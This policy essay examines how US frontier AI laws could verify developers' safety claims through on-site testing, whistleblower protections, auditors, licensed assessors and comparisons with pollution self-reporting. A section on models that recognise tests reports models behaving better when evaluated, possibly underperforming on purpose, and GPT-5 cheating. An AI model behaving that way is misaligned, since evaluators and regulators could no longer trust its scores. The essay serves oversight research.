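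Officials should test the model on the developer's computers. If the developer lets them run and retrain it there, the office will very rarely need its own copy of the weights. They could work in a room with no internet connection and a single slow outgoing link for results. If the weights took up one terabyte and the link carried at most 10 megabytes a day, smuggling the weights out through it would take more than 270 years. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out storage devices, as they already do at secure government facilities.

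On-site testing creates the opposite problem, since the developer might watch the office's secret tests and train its next model to pass them. Some tests will also contain classified information about weapons, so the developer would have to set aside machines that its own staff could not monitor during the test, or use specialised hardware that hides each side's data from the other. For the most dangerous topics, a national laboratory might be the only suitable place, and the developer would have to trust the laboratory with an encrypted copy of the model for a few days. The developer might also supply a different model from the one it sells. That risk is easier to reduce, because the office could record the fingerprint of the tested file and later compare it with that of the file running on the developer's servers.

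Developers also have reason to worry that officials could misuse an unfiltered model. For example, an official testing whether it can break into computers could use it for an actual break-in. The office should record every query in a log that testers cannot change. An inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, should review the log, and the law should bar the government from using this access for anything except verification. Testers could still misuse the model, but they would know that someone else would read their queries.

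### Employees as a source

An employee may know about the 26% score before any investigator thinks to ask. Employees can also point the office to the right file, which makes every other power easier to use.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a false report might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not use a contract to stop them. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

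The burden of proof matters in these cases because an employer can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for a legitimate reason.

The June draft had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats employee protections as one of the draft's main requirements for frontier AI, alongside transparency, incident reporting and independent verification. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes these protections as having no expiry date, so they would have outlasted the draft's three-year ban on state laws. Employees could not have signed these rights away. That rule would have mattered because, until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements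 that could have cost departing staff their vested shares if they criticised the company.

The July text keeps none of this. ARI objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The public incident channel only partly answers that objection, because it accepts only reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who knew that a published test score was false would often have no such incident to report.

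A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over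 AI risks* (October 2026).

Either account could be wholly or partly true. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, particularly if those secrets would help someone steal a model. It could also use a broad confidentiality policy to remove people whose findings were inconvenient. A court could examine the messages, the policy and how the company had treated other employees who broke it, and SB 53's burden of proof would suit that inquiry. But the act may not protect the conversations Korbak described, because it covers disclosures to authorities and to certain colleagues, and METR is neither.

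Besides restoring the June protections, Congress should extend the incident channel to cover false or missing disclosures. It should also protect what employees tell the auditors and IVOs that the law requires their company to hire. The July text gives these assessors the right to interview staff, but engineers will probably hold back if they expect to lose their jobs for answering frankly.

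## Whether outside assessors can verify what developers say

Under the July text, auditors check whether large developers followed their own frameworks, and IVOs judge whether the frameworks and safeguards of very large developers are good enough. Suppose a very large developer promises to hold back any model that completes more than 90% of the tasks in a biological weapons test, then releases one that completes 85%. The auditor would have to report that the developer kept its promise, but the IVO ought to report that the 90% threshold was far too high.

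### The compliance audit

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives does not require auditors to have a licence. An auditing firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing methods. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

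The developer must give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence of its own if the developer later disputes the findings. Congress could let auditors leave on site a sealed copy of their notes that the developer could not alter or destroy.

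In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The assessment of internal controls must cover whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

The first round of audits may not reveal much. A developer's framework is due on the same day as its deadline for hiring an auditor, so the first auditors might have only a few weeks of conduct to examine. No generally accepted methods exist yet for auditing AI safety frameworks, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same records. The July text has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and the risk of losing a licence applies only to licensed auditors.

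### An IVO from licence to report

An applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers the applicant's tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and follow up on them, how it will keep pace with new models, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary can consult panels of experts on particular risks.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No honest applicant could meet the second condition if it is taken literally, because an assessor can recommend safeguards but cannot make a developer adopt them. Congress should instead require applicants to have sound methods.

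Once the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO, every developer in the top tier has one year to hire an IVO, even if the only licensed one can take just one client. If the Under Secretary never licenses an IVO, developers never have to hire one.

After that, a normal cycle might run as follows:

1. On 1 March the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Its lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The report must describe any limits on the IVO's access.
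2. By 15 March the developer tells the IVO which of the recommended corrections it has made or intends to make.
3. By 22 March the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By 31 March the developer files its framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
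5. By 1 September the IVO submits its next report. It can choose a shorter interval if the risks are changing quickly.

The developer's filing must also summarise the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, although the bill does not require the IVO's report to include one. The Under Secretary can add that requirement by regulation.

An IVO's findings can become outdated within six months. Suppose the IVO concludes on 10 June that a new way of getting round the developer's filters has invalidated a favourable finding from March. It must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary by 17 June. If each party takes the full time allowed, the developer replies on 24 June, the IVO gives its opinion on 1 July and the developer files its response on 8 July. If the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter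 to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

The public might see none of this, because the developer has to publish only the regular reports. The favourable summary from March could stay on its website until 1 October with no sign that the IVO had changed its mind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that findings lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Congress could apply this by requiring developers to mark a finding as out of date within two days of its withdrawal.

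### Losing a licence and facing a lawsuit

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of these problems:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate, or the IVO has departed from it in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its duties under the act.
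- Models it verified have fallen short of acceptable risk mitigation.

An IVO can escape the penalty for a failed model by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to recommend every precaution they can think of. A report with 150 recommendations would protect the IVO's licence but make the five that mattered hard to find, so the rules should require IVOs to rank their recommendations.

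Revocation may also be too drastic to use. If there were only three IVOs, closing one could leave two or three developers without an assessor, and the July text sets no grace period for finding another. Accounting regulators have had a similar problem since 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed and left four firms to audit most of the largest American companies. The Under Secretary should be able to fine an IVO or stop it from taking new clients.

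Lawsuits would do little to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO is immune from claims over losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It roughly requires intentional wrongdoing despite an obvious and very high risk of harm. A company that lost $2 billion in property because an IVO carelessly skipped a test could not sue the IVO.

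Some protection from liability is reasonable. An IVO with 60 employees could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe and probably could not buy insurance against one, so full liability might leave the country with no IVOs. But the July text protects any IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment, however careless its work. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours only for auditors who follow established best practices, and warn against leaving a gap in liability. Congress could remove the immunity for gross negligence but cap damages at, say, five times the IVO's fee.

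The July text forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence and be prosecuted for making false statements to the government, but it would face no civil penalty under the act.

### What an assessor can establish

How much an assessor can prove depends on the claim. Most claims in a framework or transparency report raise one of the questions in this table.

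| Question | Method | Access needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the test? | Compare the test logs with separate records of computing use | Both sets of records | Someone may have altered both |
| Can someone else reproduce the score? | Rerun all or part of the test | The model, the test and the exact settings | The test may be too easy, or the model may recognise it |
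| Did the developer release the model it tested? | Compare the files' digital fingerprints and the two versions' answers | Test records and live servers | The developer can change the product the next day |
| Did staff follow the promised process? | Examine cases picked at random and interview the people involved | Internal documents and staff | Staff may have gone through the motions |
| Is the judgement about risk sound? | Have independent experts reach their own conclusion from the evidence | Everything the developer relied on or left out | Experts can disagree, and often nobody can prove who is right |

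In the earlier example, a developer reports 500 runs of a biological weapons test and a 12% success rate. Each run uses computing time, which a billing or scheduling system usually records separately from the team's test log. If the billing records show 900 runs, the auditor knows to ask about the other 400.

An assessor with a few days' access could catch a large understatement of the score without repeating the whole test. If the true success rate is 12%, about 95% of reruns with 100 independent attempts will produce between 6 and 18 successes. A model with a true rate of 26% would land in that range only about 4% of the time. Detecting small differences would take many more attempts.

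Assessors still accept many scores without checking them. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. This was a sensible use of the time, but it left most of the 212 scores unchecked. If a tenth of the scores were false, rerunning 20 picked at random would give an assessor about an 89% chance of finding at least one false score.

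Comparing file fingerprints is not enough to confirm that a developer released the model it tested. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The public product also includes filters, tools and hidden instructions that are not in the model file. An assessor should therefore give the tested version and the public product the same several hundred prompts and investigate any large differences in their responses.

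Timing also makes verification harder, because assessors may test a model before it is final. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but had written them on 23 September about a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Early testing gives the developer time to act on the results, but an IVO should then repeat the most important tests on the final version, especially if training has continued.

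When a developer promises to follow a process, documents can show that it completed the required steps without showing that it did so carefully. If its head of safety approved a 200-page risk assessment four minutes after receiving it, the approval would still comply with a framework that required only a signature. An auditor would learn more by asking when the process last delayed a release and what the reviewer had objected to.

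The IVO's own verdict falls in the hardest category, because the IVO has to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. At a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, though many people would find that risk alarming. At a 1 in 20 chance, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. No existing test can establish which probability is right.

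The rules should require IVOs to publish their range of estimates and the evidence that would change them, because a bare finding of "acceptable" would suggest much more certainty than any assessor could justify.

### Models that recognise a test

Rerunning a developer's test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. Some models can detect when a scenario looks artificial. A model might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. If it did so consistently, an assessor would get the same misleading score as the developer.

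When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was holding back, and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many instances of the model cheating.

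This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and because the checklist relied on OpenAI to answer truthfully. METR expected that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

An assessor with deeper access can also interfere with the model's internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests. When its researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on detecting that it was being tested. The method cannot show that the researchers found every such pattern.

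Making tests harder to recognise also helps. An assessor can build them from real work sessions, with the same tools and messy files, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in logs of ordinary use. This requires access to customers' or employees' sessions, so the developer would have to remove private information first. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements should make every IVO report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and how its behaviour differed when it did. Even then, finding no bad behaviour would only lower the probability that some is hidden.

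### Who should choose and pay the assessor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment.

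The researchers and the state's pollution regulator used a lottery to assign 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

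Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants audited under the new system then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

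The July text is much closer to the old system.

| Gujarat's new system | July text |
|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the auditor at random | The developer chooses its auditor and its IVO |
| The auditor gets a fixed fee from a central fund | The developer pays, though a compliance auditor's fee may not depend on the result |
| Technicians repeat a random sample of readings | The Under Secretary may order repeat assessments of very large developers, but does not have to |
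| Accurate auditors earn more | No equivalent |

The ban on result-based fees addresses only the most direct financial pressure on auditors. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to reach the result the client prefers. The ban also does not cover IVOs, whose fees the July text leaves to the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules.

The Gujarat experiment does not settle how Congress should organise AI audits. Its reforms were introduced together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and show that the auditor was wrong, but a second IVO that disagrees about catastrophic risk may be no closer to the truth. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants that needed fairly similar audits, while the top tier of AI developers might contain six companies and the country might have three IVOs. The regulator in Gujarat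 could also close plants, which gave their owners a strong reason to care about an honest reading.

Still, the incentive to please the client is the same, and it is probably stronger where the findings are matters of opinion. Without a measurement such as a chimney reading to constrain them, auditors have more room to shade the truth when they judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

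The November revision would move towards the Gujarat model by having the government assign assessors to developers. This is a big improvement on the July text, but it would also let an administration send a lenient IVO to a company it likes and a hostile one to a company it dislikes. Congress could prevent most of this by requiring a public lottery among licensed IVOs with no conflict of interest, followed by a fixed term of perhaps three years. Developers should pay through the agency, so that they cannot pressure an IVO by disputing its invoices.

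Repeat checks may matter even more than assignment, and the Under Secretary could begin them under the July text, because the power to order an extra assessment expressly covers reproducing earlier findings. Six developers would produce at least 12 IVO reports a year. If a different IVO repeated the main tests in a fifth of them, that would add two or three assessments. The agency should choose the reports to recheck at random and announce the policy in advance, because an IVO is more likely to be careful if it knows that a competitor might repeat its work.

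### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives the clearest recent example of what an outside assessor can add. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the document disclosed much that Anthropic had not made public before, some of it alarming. One section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

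Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

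METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They differed over emphasis and uncertainty, so a compliance auditor looking for outright false statements might have found nothing to report. METR noticed the problem because it could compare the public and private wording.

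METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared the most sensitive kind of information about training, including how much computing power went to each area of research and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's account in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment.

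Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. On the benchmark data alone, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Even with months of access, capable assessors could only partly reduce the uncertainty on this kind of question.

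Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz writes that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further progress, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

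Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could make the race between developers worse. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were embarrassing, and the public cannot tell which is the case. Under the July text, an IVO's full report would go straight to the Under Secretary. This would partly solve the problem, because someone outside the company and its assessor could read the evidence, though the public still could not.

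The terms of voluntary reviews also vary widely, even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood with Employee-Level Access* (Sizov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, says that Anthropic gave up its veto under that arrangement and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Congress should copy that last rule, because the July text makes only the IVO's redacted report public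 and gives the IVO no express right to object to what the developer removed.

### Whether there are enough assessors

Nobody knows how many organisations could do this work, because no government licenses them and the necessary skills are still changing. The July text would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

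METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question, which gives a rough idea of how many assessors would be needed. If an IVO's report needed that much effort for each of five risks, and six developers each got two reports a year, the work would occupy about 37 specialists for 45 weeks a year. Twenty-one compliance audits at 20 person-weeks each would take another nine people. The profession would be tiny compared with accountancy, but AI developers, CAISI and the new office would all be trying to hire the same people.

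Money may be less of a problem than recruitment, at least for METR, the best-known assessor. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At $300,000 a year per specialist, that would pay for more than 230 years of work, although METR plans to spend the money on research and incident investigations as well as risk assessments.

The experienced assessors also have ties to developers. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Accenture therefore has a commercial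 reason to want Claude to look safe.

The licensing rules should define "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", because a strict reading could exclude almost everyone who has done this work before and a loose one would let a developer's business partner certify its safety. The rules should let an IVO accept free model access and use it only for the assessment, since nobody can test a model without access. They should bar an IVO from holding equity in, forming sales partnerships with, or doing other consulting for any developer it assesses. Brundage and colleagues would also require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. That would make hiring harder in the first few years, so the rules might start with a six-month wait and lengthen it later.

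The same paper is the most detailed current proposal for audit standards. It sets out four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** involves more access to private information and looks at the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
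- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The July text calls for a level of certainty from IVOs that, on this account, nobody can yet provide. The Under Secretary could make each IVO state its level of assurance on the first page, so that readers would not mistake a level 1 review for proof that a developer had told the truth. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain from compulsory audits, so its case for more auditing needs careful examination, but the paper states plainly how little current audits can prove.

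Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors by speciality and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms in 2002. Specialities make sense because few firms have expertise in both virology and computer security. The July text already lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. A separate oversight body seems excessive for three or four IVOs, and the Under Secretary's office could do its job for now.

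Access and independence are of little use if the assessor lacks expertise. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. The Under Secretary could test expertise by giving applicants a model with a hidden dangerous ability and a set of logs with planted omissions, then licensing only those who found enough of them.

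Assessors also have to keep secrets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An IVO with several clients would hold descriptions of weaknesses at more than one leading developer, so it should do as much of its work as possible on the developers' premises.

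The White House has told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December, before any agency has set standards or licensed anyone. By the time an Under Secretary has to decide which assessors are independent, many applicants may already have worked for developers for a year or more.

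## What pollution reporting shows about self-reported data

Auditors and IVOs could recheck only a sample of what AI developers file, so the government would have to take most of the figures on trust. American factories have reported their own pollution to the federal government on a similar basis since 1988, and researchers have compared some of those reports with outside measurements.

### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

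The factories' reports go into the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and a similar plant in West Virginia also had a serious leak.

A facility must report if it is in a covered industry, such as manufacturing or metal mining, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the facility makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it otherwise uses. By 1 July it must report how much of each chemical it released into the air, water and land during the previous year, and how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. For 2017, 21,456 facilities filed 79,435 reports, according to the EPA Office of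 Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent* (2020).

Congress did not require these facilities to measure anything new. EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* explains that they use monitoring data if they already collect it for another reason, and otherwise make "reasonable estimates". *TRI Data Quality Activities* (Senthil, 2017) lists the usual methods: engineering calculations, published emission factors (typical releases per unit of production) and material balances.

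In a material balance, a plant estimates how much of a chemical it released by subtracting the amount it can account for from the amount it bought. Suppose it buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent, ships 60,000 pounds in its products and sends 35,000 pounds to a recycler. It reports the other 5,000 pounds as released. If the products really contained 58,800 pounds, 2% less than the plant thought, the true release was 6,200 pounds, almost a quarter more than it reported. Congress knew that such estimates might not match actual releases, according to the National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates*, but using estimates kept costs down and let the first reports arrive within two years.

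The EPA checks the reports mostly by looking for unusual figures. Since 2013, facilities have had to file through software that warns them about likely errors. After the deadline, staff contact facilities whose releases changed most from the previous year, those that reported little air pollution from a large stock of a chemical that evaporates easily, and those that filed identical figures two years running. They also follow up with facilities that filed last year but not this year, which works well. In the years that the EPA Office of Inspector General examined, reports that arrived too late for the EPA's annual analysis covered less than 0.5% of releases.

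The EPA rarely inspects facilities in person. In fiscal 1995 it inspected 612 facilities, filed 139 civil complaints and settled 69 cases for an average of about $15,000 each, according to EPA's *Compliance and Enforcement*. If about 22,000 facilities were reporting then, as in 2013, each would be inspected about once every 36 years on average. Almost all the complaints since 1988 had been against facilities that filed nothing, so a company that reported a wrong number was unlikely to face one. The EPA has also surveyed some sites to check their figures, but EPA's *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary and confidential.

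The agency has since paid more attention to accuracy. The 2024 cases on EPA's *TRI Compliance and Enforcement* page include settlements or fines for All American Asphalt and COIM USA over inaccurate reports. The agency also found a cheaper way than inspections to address missing reports. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit themselves during a campaign on nitrate compounds, and reporting rose from 60% to 98%, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*. An AI office with perhaps two dozen developers to watch would easily notice a missing report but would have much more trouble detecting a wrong one.

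### Comparing the reports with outside measurements

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) reports two tests suggesting that some TRI figures were wrong. The first compared the air emissions plants reported with the concentrations EPA monitors recorded. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops.

The second test used Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many kinds of numbers. Under this law, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. It tends to hold for quantities that grow or shrink by percentages over a wide range. Emissions must double to go from 1,000 pounds to 2,000 but rise only 11% to go from 9,000 to 10,000, so more figures start with 1. People who make up numbers usually don't reproduce this pattern.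 Where the monitors' readings had more low first digits than high ones, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the same of the reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid failed the test.

Neither test proves that any particular plant lied. A monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including traffic and plants too small to report, and wind can carry a plant's emissions away from the monitor. Honest rounding can distort the digits, as can the use of the same emission factor by many plants. The digit test also misses the simplest kind of fraud. If every plant halved its true figure, the digits would still follow Benford's law, because the law holds whatever units the numbers are in.

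Later digit tests have been more reassuring. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) examined lead reports around a change in regulation and found signs that the reports had become more accurate. But few researchers have tried to check self-reported data of this kind, according to *Validity and Self-Reported Data*.

Direct measurement has revealed much bigger errors. In 2000 scientists flew instruments downwind of petrochemical plants around Houston. Thomas Ryerson and colleagues reported in 2003 that plants were emitting far more ethylene and propylene, which help form smog, than the official inventories showed, in some cases more than ten times as much. Those inventories relied largely on the companies' own estimates.

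The EPA could have caught some TRI errors without measuring anything, by comparing factories' reports. Many factories send waste to public sewage plants, and their reports have to cover what the sewage plant then releases. The EPA supplies default percentages for how much of each chemical is released, which a factory can change without giving evidence. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that from 2014 to 2017 these changes cut the reported releases by about 19%. Some of the changes may have been right, but they can't all have been, because the 2017 data had more than 800 cases of factories sending the same chemical to the same sewage plant and reporting different percentages. In one case, a factory reported that the sewage plant released 37% of the lead it received, and another factory reported 100%.

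The EPA already had both reports. After the audit, it agreed to look for such conflicts every year. *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (Sheehan, 2019) warned that the EPA had also miscalculated the totals it published for sewage plants.

### Programmes with stronger measurement

Power plants under the Acid Rain Program have much less freedom to estimate. Congress set up the programme in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, and gave plants tradable allowances, each covering one ton. Each ton therefore had a price, so plants had to measure their emissions accurately. Coal-fired plants must have instruments in their smokestacks that take a reading at least every 15 minutes. The plants send hourly figures to the EPA every quarter, calibrate the instruments daily, and regularly check them against separate equipment.

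Instruments sometimes fail, and a dishonest operator could switch one off when emissions are high. The EPA's rules for missing sulphur dioxide readings remove most of the benefit of doing so.

| Share of hours with valid readings | What the plant must report for a gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: the average of the readings just before and after. Longer: that average or a level that only 10% of recent readings exceeded, whichever is higher |
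| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average. Longer: that average or a level that only 5% of recent readings exceeded, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce |

An operator with poor records has to report more pollution than it probably emitted and use allowances to cover the reported amount, so reliable measurement saves it money. The EPA does not have to prove tampering for this rule to apply.

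The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program began with data for 2010 and now collects reports from more than 8,000 emitters and suppliers across 47 types of source, according to EPA (2025). Some plants report readings from smokestack monitors, while others estimate their emissions by multiplying the fuel they burn by an emission factor. The filing software flags entries outside the expected range, and the EPA then compares each report with earlier years, similar facilities and other data. If the EPA notifies a company of a substantial error, the company has 45 days to correct the report or show that the report was correct. Congress could add the same duty to correct or justify a report to the FRONTIER Act in one sentence.

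The greenhouse gas programme may not last much longer. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting for most types of source and suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. Under the proposal, the last reports from 46 of the 47 categories would be those for 2024 (EPA, 2026). In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October. EPA expected to finish the repeal by October (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*), but on 13 October it was still only a proposal (Jones, 2026, *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*). Meanwhile, some states are expanding their own programmes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

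The EPA can propose this because it created the programme by regulation. The TRI's basic reporting duty is in a statute, so only Congress can end it. The July text also puts the main AI filing duties in the statute, and Congress should keep them there.

*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that many oil and gas companies asked the EPA to keep the greenhouse gas programme, but that the industry also pushed to weaken a new method of calculating methane emissions. One industry consultant predicted that the method would multiply some companies' reported methane by between four and ten, even if their actual emissions stayed the same. AI developers would have a similar reason to fight over which tests they must run and which settings they must use, and these technical rules will probably get much less public attention than the standard's main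 duties.

### How measurement can fail

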